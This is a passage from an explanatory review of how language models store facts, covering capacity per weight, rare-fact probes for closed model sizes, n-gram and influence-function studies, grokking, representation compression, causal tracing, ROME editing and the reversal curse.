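| 100 exposures | 1 |
| 100 exposures, seven-eighths junk | 0.05 |
| 100 exposures, seven-eighths junk, useful text marked | 0.5 |
| 1,000 exposures, seven-eighths junk | 0.8 |

The mark was a special token at the start of each useful biography, much like a web address at the top of a page. Adding it recovered most of the loss, even without any explanation of what it meant. Junk that repeated the same 1,000 people did no harm. The damage seems to come from facts that are always new and appear too few times to be learned.

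Allen-Zhu and Li use the 2-bit figure to estimate that a model with 7 billion weights could hold 14 billion bits of knowledge, more than English Wikipedia and English textbooks contain together. This claim is much less well supported than the 2-bit figure itself. They put the two sources at no more than 20.5 billion words and believe, but didn't measure, that these contain fewer than 14 billion bits, which would be under 0.7 bits of knowledge per word. Web data also doesn't give every fact 1,000 clean exposures.

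In *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, Lu and colleagues (2024) also found that the number of stored facts grows in proportion to model size, but their estimate is far less optimistic. They estimated that memorising all of Wikidata, the structured database linked to Wikipedia, would take about a trillion weights and 100 passes over the data. The two estimates don't necessarily contradict each other, because Wikidata and Wikipedia contain different facts. But they show that capacity per weight is of little use for predicting whether a model can hold a real body of knowledge unless we also know how many bits that knowledge contains.

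### Why 3.6 and 2 are both plausible

The two figures measure different things. The 3.6 bits include everything a network can store about noise when it has nothing else to learn. The 2 bits include only names and facts, not the capacity the network uses for grammar, sentence templates and the spelling of names. The network must also be able to recall the facts after many different openings, whereas a random string always appears in the same form.

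The number of exposures per item was also very different. A million steps of 2,048 strings comes to about 2 billion exposures. A network with a capacity of 36,000 strings, trained on a set of about that size, sees each string more than 50,000 times. The biography networks saw each fact at most 1,000 times. Allen-Zhu and Li doubt that longer training would raise their figure much, but going from 100 exposures to 1,000 had doubled it.

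Neither team trained the same network on both kinds of data, so we can't say how much of the gap each difference explains. Morris and colleagues say the lower figure came from quantisation, or rounding the weights, but Allen-Zhu and Li got it from the loss and used rounding only as a further test. The 2-bit figure is the better guide to what a model knows, though it is probably too high for facts that appear rarely. If we want an upper limit on what the model might have memorised, 3.6 bits is better.

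### Can a model store its whole training corpus?

One of Meta's Llama 3 models has 8 billion weights and trained on about 15 trillion tokens. At 3.6 bits per weight, it can store 28.8 billion bits, or 3.6 gigabytes. At four bytes per token, the training text takes up 60 terabytes, nearly 17,000 times as much. The capacity comes to about 0.002 bits for each token of training text. (Morris and colleagues put this corpus at about 7 terabytes on disk, but that would be less than half a byte per token and is probably a mistake.)

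Comparing the model's capacity with the size of the raw text overstates the gap, because the text can be compressed. At the 3 bits per token assumed for Olmo 3, the corpus shrinks to about 5.6 terabytes, which is still around 1,600 times the model's capacity. The model couldn't hold the whole corpus even if large models can store more than 3.6 bits per weight. If every weight used all of its 16 bits, the total would be 16 gigabytes, and the compressed corpus would still be 350 times larger.

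Olmo 3 has more capacity relative to its data. Its 32 billion weights could hold about 14 gigabytes, or 0.02 bits for each of its 5.5 trillion pretraining tokens.

Even with an average this low, a model could store particular passages. At 3 bits per token, 28.8 billion bits could hold 9.6 billion tokens of text. That is roughly 7 billion words, compared with the 4.5 billion in English Wikipedia in early 2024. A real model must store much less than 7 billion words of text because it needs room for other information, but it could still hold a great many passages word for word while losing more than 99.9% of the corpus.

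### Estimating a closed model's size from what it knows

If facts take up room in the weights, we should be able to estimate a model's number of weights from the facts it stores. That would be useful because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic don't publish the sizes of their models. Bojie Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, tried this with 1,400 questions whose answers can't be worked out by reasoning, such as when an obscure museum opened or what a little-known computer scientist works on. Even if a reader can narrow a founding year to a 500-year period, specifying the exact year takes another 9 bits.

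Li sorted the questions into seven levels of difficulty according to which of six models, from very small to very large, could answer them. He then tested 93 open models with published sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion weights. Each tenfold increase in size added about 16 percentage points to the score. He estimated a closed model's size by finding where its score fell on this trend line.

The method works moderately well on models of known size. When Li left each open model out of the fit and estimated its size from the others, the typical error was a factor of about 1.5, and 72% of the estimates were within a factor of two. Some were far off, such as 490 billion weights for a 70-billion-weight Nvidia model and 18 billion for Meta's 109-billion-weight Llama 4 Scout. For a closed model, the 90% range runs from about a third of the estimate to three times it. Li estimates that OpenAI's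 GPT-5.5 has 4.7 trillion weights, with a range of 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

That is a revised estimate. The first version of the paper put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion weights. Sturb and LawrenceC (2026) rebutted it on the forum LessWrong in *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*. Wrong answers lost points, so a model's average at some level of difficulty could fall below zero. They found that Li's code raised these negative averages to zero, although his text said it didn't. This helped small models, which guess a lot, and so flattened the line relating score to size. On a flatter line, a few extra points at the top correspond to many more weights. They also flagged 131 questions as ambiguous or wrong, many of them about researchers who share a name with someone else.

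With both problems corrected, their estimate for GPT-5.5 fell to about 1.5 trillion parameters. They don't trust that number either, and cite it as evidence that the method is too sensitive to its setup. Li agreed, replying that he had produced the paper, code and data with AI agents in about four days, and that the method currently "cannot reliably estimate the parameter counts of closed-source models". Twelve reasonable combinations of scoring rules and calibration models gave estimates for GPT-5.5 from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion.

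The revised version drops the penalty for wrong answers, removes 89 faulty questions and reports ranges. It still can't distinguish a model that doesn't know a fact from one that declines to answer. Li's estimates for Anthropic's Claude Opus fall from 892 billion weights for version 4.5 to 236 billion for version 4.8, and he attributes the drop to more frequent refusals rather than a smaller model. Only two of the open models he used had a trillion weights or more, so the largest estimates depend heavily on extending the line.

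Mixture-of-experts models use only a fraction of their weights for each token. In Li's data, the total number of weights in these models predicted their scores better than the number used per token. Allen-Zhu and Li had found the same under controlled conditions, where a network with 32 experts per layer used under 9% of its weights at a time but lost only about a quarter of its capacity per weight.

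The other result is that newer models stored no more rare facts than older ones of the same size, within the margin of error, among 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. But scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 percentage points a month at a fixed size. Sturb and LawrenceC tried several ways to disprove the finding about rare facts, using the first version's data, and none succeeded.

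A fixed limit on bits per weight would explain this, but these models may not be full. Newer models may do no better on rare facts simply because the training text still mentions them too rarely. Li also found that models were more likely to know a fact about something if its Wikipedia page had more views, which he takes as a sign of how often people write about it. The biography experiments showed that a network learns very little from facts it has rarely seen, especially when they are mixed with a lot of other material.

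## Does the model memorise its corpus or learn general rules from it?

A model's weights have room for only a tiny part of its training text. People mainly describe what remains as a table of phrases, a blurred copy of the web, or a set of procedures. Each description leads to different expectations about when a model will be right.

### Three pictures of what the weights hold

Language modelling has long used lookup tables. An n-gram model counts which token follows each short run of tokens in a corpus. If "time" follows "once upon a" in 990 of 1,000 cases, the model gives it a probability of 0.99. We have good reason to expect a neural network to do something similar, because matching these frequencies minimises its log-loss on common phrases.

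In 2023, the writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG of the web. JPEG saves space by leaving out detail that people hardly notice. In an example from *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, by the Princeton researcher Conklin, a photo shrinks from about 25 megabytes to 3. The comparison accounts well for a common kind of error, in which a model gives a believable but wrong opening date for a museum. Conklin argues that the loss of detail is also useful, because a format that drops the peculiarities of each text has to put similar texts close together. An unfamiliar prompt then ends up near familiar ones.

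Learning a procedure can save space because a rule can be much smaller than the set of results it produces. For example, there are a million ordered pairs of whole numbers below 1,000. Storing each pair's sum separately, at up to 11 bits each, would take about 11 million bits, or more than 5 million weights at 2 bits per weight. Column addition needs only the hundred sums of two single digits and a rule for carrying.

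| Picture | Rare facts | Arithmetic | Unseen combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup table | right if the wording matches a stored phrase | right for sums that appear in the corpus | falls back on shorter phrases |
| Lossy copy | plausible, often wrong in detail | right for common sums, roughly right for others | blends similar texts |
| Procedures | no help, since no rule implies the fact | right for any numbers the rule covers | right if the steps are familiar |

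A model could do all of these things, on different questions or even within one answer.

### How far does a table of phrases get?

*Understanding Transformers via N-gram Statistics* (Nguyen, 2024) measured how often a table of phrase counts agrees with a trained network. Nguyen trained a model with 160 million weights on the 480 million tokens of TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that GPT-4 wrote, and counted the phrases in the same text. He then compared the model with the table on 100 stories outside the training set.

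The simplest table finds the longest run of recent tokens, up to seven, that also occurs in the training data, and predicts whatever usually came next. Its top choice matched the network's 57% of the time. Nguyen also tried more flexible rules, which can match each recent token exactly, leave it out, or accept any token in its place. After "the tired dog", for example, one rule looks up that exact phrase and another looks up "the" and "dog" with any word between them. With seven tokens of context, there are 378 such rules. For each prediction, he picked the rule whose probabilities came closest to the network's.

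| Tokens of context | 1 | 3 | 5 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the longest match (%) | 30.0 | 48.7 | 54.6 | 56.7 |
| Agreement with the best of all rules (%) | 30.0 | 54.3 | 68.8 | 78.0 |

A slightly different measure of closeness raised the last figure to 79%. The best rule agreed 68% of the time with a model that had 1.4 billion weights and was trained on Wikipedia.

These high figures overstate how well a lookup table matches the network, because Nguyen chose each rule after seeing the network's prediction. With 378 rules available, some will agree with the prediction by luck. Nguyen says the rules describe the predictions but don't explain them, since they give no way to tell in advance which rule will apply. Making that choice is a large part of what the network does. The 57% is a fairer score for a real lookup table. Children's stories are also an easy case.

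During training, the network's predictions first moved towards the simple rules. They later moved away from rules with four tokens of context or fewer, while still getting closer to those with six or seven. In another run, Nguyen trained a larger model on the stories ten times over, until it got worse at predicting new ones. It also got worse at predicting from only the last few tokens, even on the training stories. He takes this to mean the network was memorising long passages at the expense of short patterns that carry over to other text.

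Neural networks aren't especially good at acting as lookup tables. *Transformers*, the design behind nearly all current language models, can in principle represent any n-gram model, which is a table of probabilities for the next word given the previous few. But *Can Transformers Learn n-gram Language Models?* (2024) found that transformers learned n-gram models with arbitrary probabilities less well than simple counting methods did. A network that stored phrases by default should have done well on this task.

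### Which documents lie behind an answer?

Agreement with phrase counts doesn't reveal which training texts a model relies on. To find out directly, researchers would have to remove a document from the corpus, repeat the pretraining run and see how the probability of an answer changed. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, estimated the result with influence functions, a method from statistics. For a document x, the estimate is

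influence(x) = gᵀ H⁻¹ d

Here d is the direction in which training on the document pushes the weights, and g is the direction that raises the log-probability of the answer fastest. H describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction, which matters because the same push moves the weights further where the loss curves less. A document scores highly if training on it moves the weights in a direction that makes the answer more likely.

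The researchers scored 5 million documents (2.5 billion tokens) for two Cohere models, one with 7 billion weights and one with 35 billion. Each model answered 40 factual questions, such as the height of the tallest mountain, and 40 maths questions. The maths questions covered two-step sums, the slope of a line through two points, and linear equations. Each model was tested on two of these types, both of which it got right at least 80% of the time.

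For the smaller model, the answer appeared in the 500 most influential documents for 55% of the factual questions but only 7.4% of the maths questions. For the larger model, the figures were 30% and 0%. The larger model's factual questions were more obscure, which probably explains its lower figure. The sample did contain some of the maths answers. For 13 of the 20 two-step sums, a search found documents containing the result of a step, but those documents weren't among the 500 most influential.

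The influential documents for maths questions often showed how to do the calculation. Code or formulas for finding a slope appeared in the top 100 documents for 16 of the 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger. In three of the four combinations of model and task, a document also tended to have a similar influence on all questions of the same kind, whatever the numbers. Most factual questions had their own influential documents. Ruis and colleagues repeated the test with questions that looked like the maths ones but needed no reasoning, and the correlation in influence between questions mostly disappeared. Some of the remaining correlation between the real maths questions came from similar formatting of the steps.

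This is good evidence for procedures in simple school maths, though it comes from a small sample of the pretraining data. The models might depend on rare documents that the sample missed. Ruis and colleagues think this unlikely, because the documents they found were so relevant and subtraction of small numbers is a common subject. For the larger model, however, influence was concentrated in a smaller share of the documents for maths than for facts, whereas one might expect a general method to draw on more of them. They suggest that a model needs to see a fact many times to memorise it, but say the result could be noise.

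Experiments that change the training data give more direct evidence that models learn procedures. *Transformers Pretrained on Procedural Data Contain Modular Structures for Algorithmic Reasoning* (2025) describes networks pretrained on sequences generated by explicit algorithms. Different kinds of sequence improved different algorithmic skills in later training. Networks can therefore learn reusable procedures from data that contains no facts about the world, although the examples of procedures in ordinary web pages are much less tidy.

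### A race between memorising and generalising

Small networks can show when a model memorises answers and when it learns the rule. In a pattern called grokking, a network first memorises its training examples, and much later starts to get new examples right. Song and Ye (2026) treat grokking as a race between two processes and time each one in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*

Their main task is division modulo a prime number, where only remainders matter. Modulo 7, for example, 3 divided by 5 is 2, because 2 × 5 = 10, which leaves a remainder of 3 when divided by 7. For a prime p there are p(p − 1) such problems. They trained small two-layer transformers on half of the problems and tested them on the rest, where memorised answers would not help.

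For p = 113, the training half contains 6,328 problems. Each answer is one of 115 tokens, so storing all the answers takes 6,328 × log₂ 115, or about 43,000 bits. Song and Ye measured their networks' capacity with random answers and got 0.785 bits per weight. (The 3.6 bits per weight in the previous section came from a different design and task.) At 0.785 bits per weight, a network with about 55,000 weights should have room to memorise the training half.

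Yet some networks with more than enough capacity to memorise the training problems learned the rule without memorising first. To explain this, Song and Ye measured how many passes over the data a network needed to memorise the same number of random answers, and how many it needed to solve 99% of the unseen division problems. When the rule was faster to learn, the network succeeded on the training problems and the new ones without a delay between them. Larger networks did both faster, but the gain was much greater for memorising. Memorising took roughly 12 × e^(11.1f) passes, where f is the fraction of the network's capacity that the answers would fill. This gives about 37 passes at one tenth of capacity and about 3,100 at one half. Past a certain size, a network memorises faster than it learns the rule, so it groks, solving the new problems only after a delay.

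Across ten primes from 97 to 139, the network size at which the two times crossed predicted the size at which grokking began. The rank correlation was 0.988, though grokking typically began at a size about 32% smaller than predicted. Song and Ye then extended their fitted curves to larger primes, where there is more to memorise. The curves implied that no network of any size would grok in every run above a prime of about 168. That boundary was only approximate, since five combinations of size and prime above it did grok in every run, at primes 173, 181 and 191. They found none at 193, 197 or 199, which is consistent with the predicted trend.

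The experiment shows that a network with room to memorise its data doesn't always do so. Its implications for a large language model are less clear. Song and Ye never filled more than about half of a network's capacity in their timing runs, whereas Llama 3's compressed corpus is some 1,600 times its capacity. More data relative to capacity favours learning the rule, which also fits the double descent described earlier. But a web corpus isn't a single task with a single rule. A model can quickly memorise a licence text that appears on thousands of pages, and no rule would produce its exact wording.

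### Compression inside the network

Researchers also study whether the network compresses the text it is currently processing. This compression would occur in its representations, the temporary rows of numbers it computes for each token. These depend on the weights, but compressing them is different from compressing a corpus into the weights.

The information bottleneck, a theory that Naftali Tishby and others developed, defines what good compression means here. Call the preceding text X, the representation Z and the text that follows Y. A representation can contain information about X that has no bearing on Y, such as the exact second in a timestamp at the top of a web page. The ideal representation drops this and keeps whatever helps with prediction. In symbols, it minimises

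I(X;Z) − β I(Y;Z)

where I is mutual information, the number of bits that one thing reveals about another, and β sets how much a bit of prediction is worth. Tishby predicted that a network would first add information about the output, then shed useless information about the input.

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning is Forgetting*, looked for these two phases in saved copies of Olmo 2, the generation before Olmo 3. They used a simplified bound on which every bit about the input is also a bit about the output. The 7- and 32-billion-weight models first expanded their representations, then slowly approached the bound once the loss began to level off. The 1-billion-weight model completed the expansion but then drifted away from the bound.

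They also compared 47 open models with their average scores on six benchmarks:

| Measure of the representations | Correlation with average score |
|---|---|
| Information about the input | −0.38 |
| Information about the output | 0.08 |
| Output information divided by input information | 0.52 |
| Information about which answer people prefer | 0.76 |

The third measure, how close a model is to the bound, predicts ability only modestly. The correlation is much weaker than the −0.93 that Huang and colleagues found between scores and plain text compression in a different set of models. The measure didn't predict how well models follow precise instructions (a correlation of 0.07), while the preference measure did somewhat better (0.39). Conklin and colleagues calculate the preference measure from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, by measuring how much information a representation contains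 about whether the answer was preferred or rejected. Post-training raised this measure in the Llama models and Gemma 3, with little change in the information about the input, but had no consistent effect on it in earlier Gemma models. Conklin and colleagues suggest that pretraining does the broad compression and that post-training modifies the information that remains.

The word "optimal" in their conclusions needs care. Their estimate assigns each representation to a mixture of 100 random directions, and uses 10,000 web samples and at most four tokens of context. They present it as a way to compare models on the same data, not as the true amount of information. They also acknowledge that earlier studies of simpler networks cast doubt on the theory. In some, the compression phase depended on the network's activation function, and in others, networks generalised without compressing.

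Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, used a geometric measure instead. The effective rank is the number of directions in which a network's representations vary substantially:

effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the share of the variation along direction i. If four directions have equal shares, the effective rank is 4. If one has 70% and the others 10% each, it falls to about 2.6.

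In Olmo 2 and in Pythia, an older family of open models, the effective rank went through three phases during pretraining. It collapsed at the start, when the models' output was repetitive. It then grew two- to threefold as the models' predictions increasingly resembled n-gram counts, with the closest match late in this phase. Finally it shrank, while accuracy on trivia questions rose sharply. This fits Nguyen's finding that networks move from short phrases to longer contexts. In this study, "memorisation" means agreement with phrase counts, mostly for matches of five tokens or fewer, so the results don't show when a model learns to recite whole passages.

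During Tülu 3.1's post-training, SFT and DPO raised the effective rank, while RLVR lowered it. After RLVR, the model solved more maths-contest problems when it had 16 attempts at each, but fewer when it had 256, which suggests that its answers had become less varied. Li and colleagues describe their findings as mainly correlational. A small mathematical model reproduced the growth and shrinkage seen during pretraining, provided that some tokens were much more common than others and the network had fewer dimensions than tokens, but that result doesn't establish that the shrinkage causes better answers.

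The weaker directions can still be necessary when effective rank falls. Keeping only the ten strongest directions in Olmo 2 7B reduced its accuracy on a science quiz from 97% to 16%, but removing only those ten left it at 97%.

The two groups even disagree about some of the same models. Conklin and colleagues found that Pythia 6.9B was still expanding its representations late in pretraining, while Li and colleagues report a contraction phase across the Pythia models. Both measures may be sound, but they measure different kinds of compression, and neither counts the facts or passages in the weights.

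### Sorting the weights by curvature

Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) looked for the difference between memorised and general material in a model's weights. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, they sorted the weights of Olmo 2 7B by curvature, which is how sharply the loss rises when the weights move away from their trained values in a given direction.

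A memorised passage has high curvature in its own set of directions, because a small change to the weights along them spoils the recitation. Other passages depend on other directions, so the curvature in any one passage's directions is low when averaged over a large body of text. As an invented example, suppose one direction has a curvature of 100 for a single passage and zero for 999 others, while a second has a curvature of 1 for all 1,000. The averages are 0.1 and 1. Directions that many texts share therefore have the highest average curvature.

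Merullo and colleagues estimated the average curvature from about 20 million tokens. In one layer, the flattest half of the directions responded 23% more strongly to memorised passages than to ordinary text, while the most curved tenth responded 26% more strongly to ordinary text. They found the same separation in an image classifier. They had given 10% of its training pictures random labels, so they knew exactly which examples it had to memorise.

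They then removed the flat directions from the model. To test recitation, they gave it 64 tokens of a training passage and checked whether it produced the next 48. Compared with an existing method, the edit suppressed recitation about as well on the passages that method had targeted, and much better on other memorised passages. It also left the model better at predicting ordinary text. Logical reasoning was preserved and in some cases improved, but arithmetic got consistently worse.

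That seems to conflict with the evidence that models do sums by a general procedure. The two results are compatible if the procedure works across numbers but is rarely needed elsewhere in the corpus. Curvature measures how widely a direction is used across the training text, so a narrow skill can have much the same curvature as a memorised passage. Merullo and colleagues similarly attribute the damage to specialised directions, whether or not the model has memorised the individual sums. Arithmetic may also suffer more from any rough edit, since one wrong digit makes an answer wrong.

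Curvature may be more useful for large groups of examples than for single ones. *Loss Curvature as a Sampling-Free Proxy for Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2026) reports on a related measure in image generators, the curvature with respect to the picture rather than the weights. This measure detected when a model began to memorise during training, but couldn't be used to tell how many copies of a particular picture the training data contained.

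The same edit to Olmo 2 also damaged its recall of facts, as expected if each fact depends on directions used for little other text. But the model could still answer factual questions when the prompt included a passage with the answer, so reading a fact from the prompt and recalling it from the weights must rely on partly different mechanisms.

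## How are facts stored in the network and looked up?

To recall a fact from its weights, a model has to produce something that isn't in the prompt. For example, a GPT model reliably continues "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle". The answer comes from the same matrix multiplications that produce every other token. Researchers use four main methods to find out which of them matter for recalling a fact.

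### Four ways to look for a fact

The simplest way to test whether a model has stored a fact is a cloze question, a sentence with a blank for the model to fill in. A right answer shows that the model can produce the fact from that wording, but a wrong answer is weaker evidence that the fact is missing, because models often answer differently when the wording changes. According to *Towards Interpreting Language Models* (2024), researchers who replaced fixed prompts with trained ones found more facts in the same models, so a cloze score is a lower bound on what a model has stored. However, Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) warn in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* that prompts trained on known facts may add knowledge instead of recalling it.

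A linear probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, the temporary numbers it computes for each token. For example, they might train one to predict a person's employer from the activations at the person's name. If the probe works on new examples, the activations contain that information in a form that a weighted sum can extract. The standard objection is that the probe, rather than the network, may have learned the task. Researchers can partly address this with control tasks, in which they give words random labels and train the same kind of probe to predict them. If it succeeds, it can memorise answers, and its success on the real task proves little. Even a probe that passes this check may rely on information that the network doesn't use.

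In activation patching, researchers copy an activation from one run of the model into another. If the output changes, the activation at that position and layer affects the answer. Unlike a probe, patching provides evidence of cause and effect, but it doesn't identify the weights that produced the activation.

Finally, researchers can edit the weights and see whether the model gives a new answer. A successful edit shows that those weights can control the answer, but not that they stored the original answer, since editing other weights might have worked too.

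### From "Space Needle" to "Seattle"

GPT models split "The Space Needle" into four tokens, the last of which is "le". Each token can draw only on the tokens before it, so the network first has the whole name at "le". In each layer, attention moves information between positions, then a feed-forward layer processes each position separately.

Feed-forward layers hold about two-thirds of the weights in a typical transformer. Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, describe each one as a memory:

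FF(x) = f(x · Kᵀ) · V

Here x is the row of numbers for the current token. Each row of K is a key, and multiplying x by a key gives a score. The function f sets negative scores to zero. Each key has a matching value, a row of V, and the layer multiplies each value by its score and adds the results. If three keys score 2, 0.5 and −1, the output is twice the first value plus half the second, and the third adds nothing.

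Geva and colleagues studied a 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia articles, with 4,096 keys in each layer. They picked 160 keys at random and retrieved the 25 pieces of training text that scored highest on each. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern in the texts for every key. In the lower layers, most patterns were about wording, such as text ending in "substitutes". In the upper layers, they were more often about meaning, such as text about TV shows.

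A value can be converted into a ranking of possible next tokens. In the lower ten layers, the top token almost never matched the word that followed the key's highest-scoring text. In the upper layers it matched up to 3.5% of the time, which is rare but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. A typical input activated hundreds of keys per layer, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top token wasn't the top token of any single value. A fact like the Space Needle's location is therefore more likely to come from many values added together than from one.

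Meng and colleagues developed a form of patching called causal tracing to find where this happens. They first run the model and save all its activations. Then they run it again with random noise added to the subject's tokens, which usually stops the model from answering correctly. In a third run, they add the noise again but restore a saved activation, and measure how much of the right answer's probability comes back. In an example from *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023), the noise reduced the probability of "Seattle" from 0.923 to 0.001.

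In GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion weights, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the activation in one middle layer at the subject's last token recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring the output of feed-forward layers recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the last token of the prompt.

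These results suggest how the model produces "Seattle". When the network processes "le", its middle feed-forward layers respond to the full name and add information about the Space Needle, including its city. Attention in later layers copies that information to "downtown", the last position, where the network converts it into the next token.

### Moving the Space Needle to Paris

If this account is right, changing one feed-forward layer should be enough to change the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this with ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), which treats the layer's second matrix, W, as a lookup from keys to values.

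To get the key for the Space Needle, k\*, ROME averages the activations at the subject's last token over 50 short random openings. It then searches for a value, v\*, that would make the network answer "Paris", with a penalty for changing how the model continues "The Space Needle is a". Finally, it replaces W with

Ŵ = W + (v\* − Wk\*)(C⁻¹k\*)ᵀ / ((C⁻¹k\*)ᵀk\*)

where C summarises the keys that occur in a sample of Wikipedia text. Multiplying the new matrix by k\* gives exactly v\*. Of all the changes that achieve this, the formula picks the one that disturbs the other stored pairs least.

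Meng and colleagues tried ROME on 7,500 false statements, one at a time. The table gives percentages for GPT-2 XL.

| Method | New answer more probable than the old one | Same test, reworded prompts | Similar subjects still correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 22.2 | 24.7 | 78.1 |
| Fine-tuning one layer | 100.0 | 87.9 | 40.4 |
| ROME | 100.0 | 96.4 | 75.4 |

After an edit that changed Pierre Curie's field from physics to medicine, the model wrote that he was known for inventing the first vaccine. It wrongly described another physicist, Robert Millikan, as an astronomer both before and after the edit.

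On average, edits worked best in the places that causal tracing identified. Hase and colleagues tested whether this held for individual facts, using 652 that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, got right. Causal tracing located many of these facts outside layers 4 to 9, where editing methods usually make changes. Yet ROME achieved 99% of the largest possible increase in the new answer's probability at layer 6, and over 96% at every other layer tested except the last.

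At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing result and the edit's success was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this only to 94.8%. Hase and colleagues also tried erasing facts, strengthening facts, and other editing methods, but tracing never explained more than an additional 3.2% of the variation.

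They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information the network has built up across other layers. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence that the original fact was stored in the edited layer. This doesn't refute the tracing results, which concern where information passes through the network.

Edits also change less than ROME's scores suggest. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports much lower scores when edits are tested on reversed statements and synonyms. ROME could make GPT-2 XL recommend a lawyer for a toothache, but this looks more like a change in word association than a change in stored facts about dentistry.

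Later work suggests that the old fact often survives the edit. *One Mask to Rule Them All* (2026) attributes the success of ROME and its successor MEMIT, which edits many facts at once, mainly to excessive attention rather than to any change in the stored fact. Edits of very different facts depended on a shared set of weights, and ROME worked less well when the researchers blocked those weights during editing. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (2026) describes a way to undo edits by keeping only the weaker components of the edited matrix. If this restores the original answers, the edit can't have erased them.

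Even so, mainstream methods of this type still change early feed-forward layers and take the key from the subject's last token, according to *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026).

### Tracing a whole circuit

Causal tracing tests one place in the network at a time, while newer methods map many connections at once in an attribution graph. *Circuit Tracing in Vision-Language Models* (2026) explains how to build one. Researchers train a transcoder, a substitute for a feed-forward layer that produces nearly the same output with only a few units, called features, active at a time. They then run a prompt and freeze the attention patterns and other nonlinear steps at their values from that run. The remaining calculation is linear, so one feature's contribution to another is its activation multiplied by the weight between them. For example, a feature with an activation of 3 and a weight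 of 0.5 to "Seattle" adds 1.5 to that token's score. Removing the smallest contributions leaves a graph that people can inspect.

*SCAN* (2026) applies this approach to 1,000 facts in Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 8B. About half of the nodes in the graphs were at the prompt's last token, and over three-quarters were either there or at the subject's last token. Causal tracing had identified the same two positions in GPT-2 XL, so the general account seems to hold for newer models.

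The graphs leave much unexplained. Because the attention patterns are frozen, a graph can show what attention copied from "le" but not why it copied from there. Transcoders also reproduce the original layers imperfectly, and the graph includes the difference as error nodes. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that in a related method, removing the error nodes severely disrupted the model, so the readable part of the circuit isn't enough to reproduce the model's behavior. Transcoders may not always be necessary, since *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) argues that the original keys and values are almost as easy to interpret as features from a separately trained network.

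### The reversal curse

Language models often recall a fact in only one direction, whereas a database that lists Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother can be searched by either name. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-4 to name the parents of 1,000 celebrities, and it succeeded 79% of the time. When they gave it those same parents' names and asked for the celebrity child, its success rate was 33%.

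The celebrity test is hard to interpret because nobody outside OpenAI knows what GPT-4 trained on, and post-training may have made it less likely to identify private people. But the base versions of Meta's first Llama models had the same weakness, so post-training is an unlikely cause. Berglund and colleagues also ran a controlled test in which they fine-tuned GPT-3 on facts about invented people, using 30 paraphrases of each fact that all put the name and description in the same order.

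| Order in training | Questions in the same order (% correct) | Questions in the reverse order (% correct) |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0 | 0.0 |
| Description, then name | 96.7 | 0.1 |

When the order was reversed, the correct name was no more probable than a random one. Larger models did no better, and neither more paraphrases nor examples of other facts in both orders helped. But models can easily reverse a statement in the prompt, so they don't lack the logic. ROME's edits have the same limitation, so changing a fact in both directions takes two edits.

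One explanation is that next-token training does not make the network store the reverse association. *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge* (2026) proves this for a simplified transformer. One block of its weight matrix maps A to B and another maps B to A, and training only on the forward direction leaves the second block at zero. *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?* (2025) instead attributes the failure to how networks represent concepts, conjecturing that they represent the same person inconsistently as the subject of a sentence and as the answer.

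Changing the training helps models answer reversed questions. In *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023), GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on a reversal task on which Llama scored zero. In *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues trained models on each text both forwards and backwards, keeping names and other chosen phrases in their normal order, and got much better results on reversed questions. They argue that more data alone won't solve the problem, because many facts are so rare that even the whole internet may not state them in both directions.

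A fair test of whether a model can reverse a fact needs the correct inverse, and *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse* (2026) points out that swapping the two names doesn't always produce it. The inverse of "A is B's mother" is "B is A's child", and a model that concluded "B is A's mother" would be making a different mistake from failing to reverse the fact.

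### Why a fact needs more than one wording

Allen-Zhu and Li found a related failure in their first biography experiments, where a network could recite one fixed biography of each person but answered almost no questions about it. They used 100,000 people, and each biography gave the person's birth date, birth city, university, subject, employer and place of work in six sentences, always in that order. After pretraining, the network predicted the first token of each fact with over 99% accuracy. As in the later experiments, they fine-tuned it on questions about half of the people and tested it on the other half.

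The network got 9.7% of the answers right. It did best on birth dates, which always came straight after the name, getting 33% of them right. A network with 682 million weights also failed, even after 1,350 passes over the biographies.

More varied biographies made a large difference:

| Biographies of each person during pretraining | Questions answered correctly (%) |
|---|---|
| One | 9.7 |
| Five wordings, same order | 41 |
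| One wording, five different orders | 70 |
| Five wordings, each in a different order | 96.6 |

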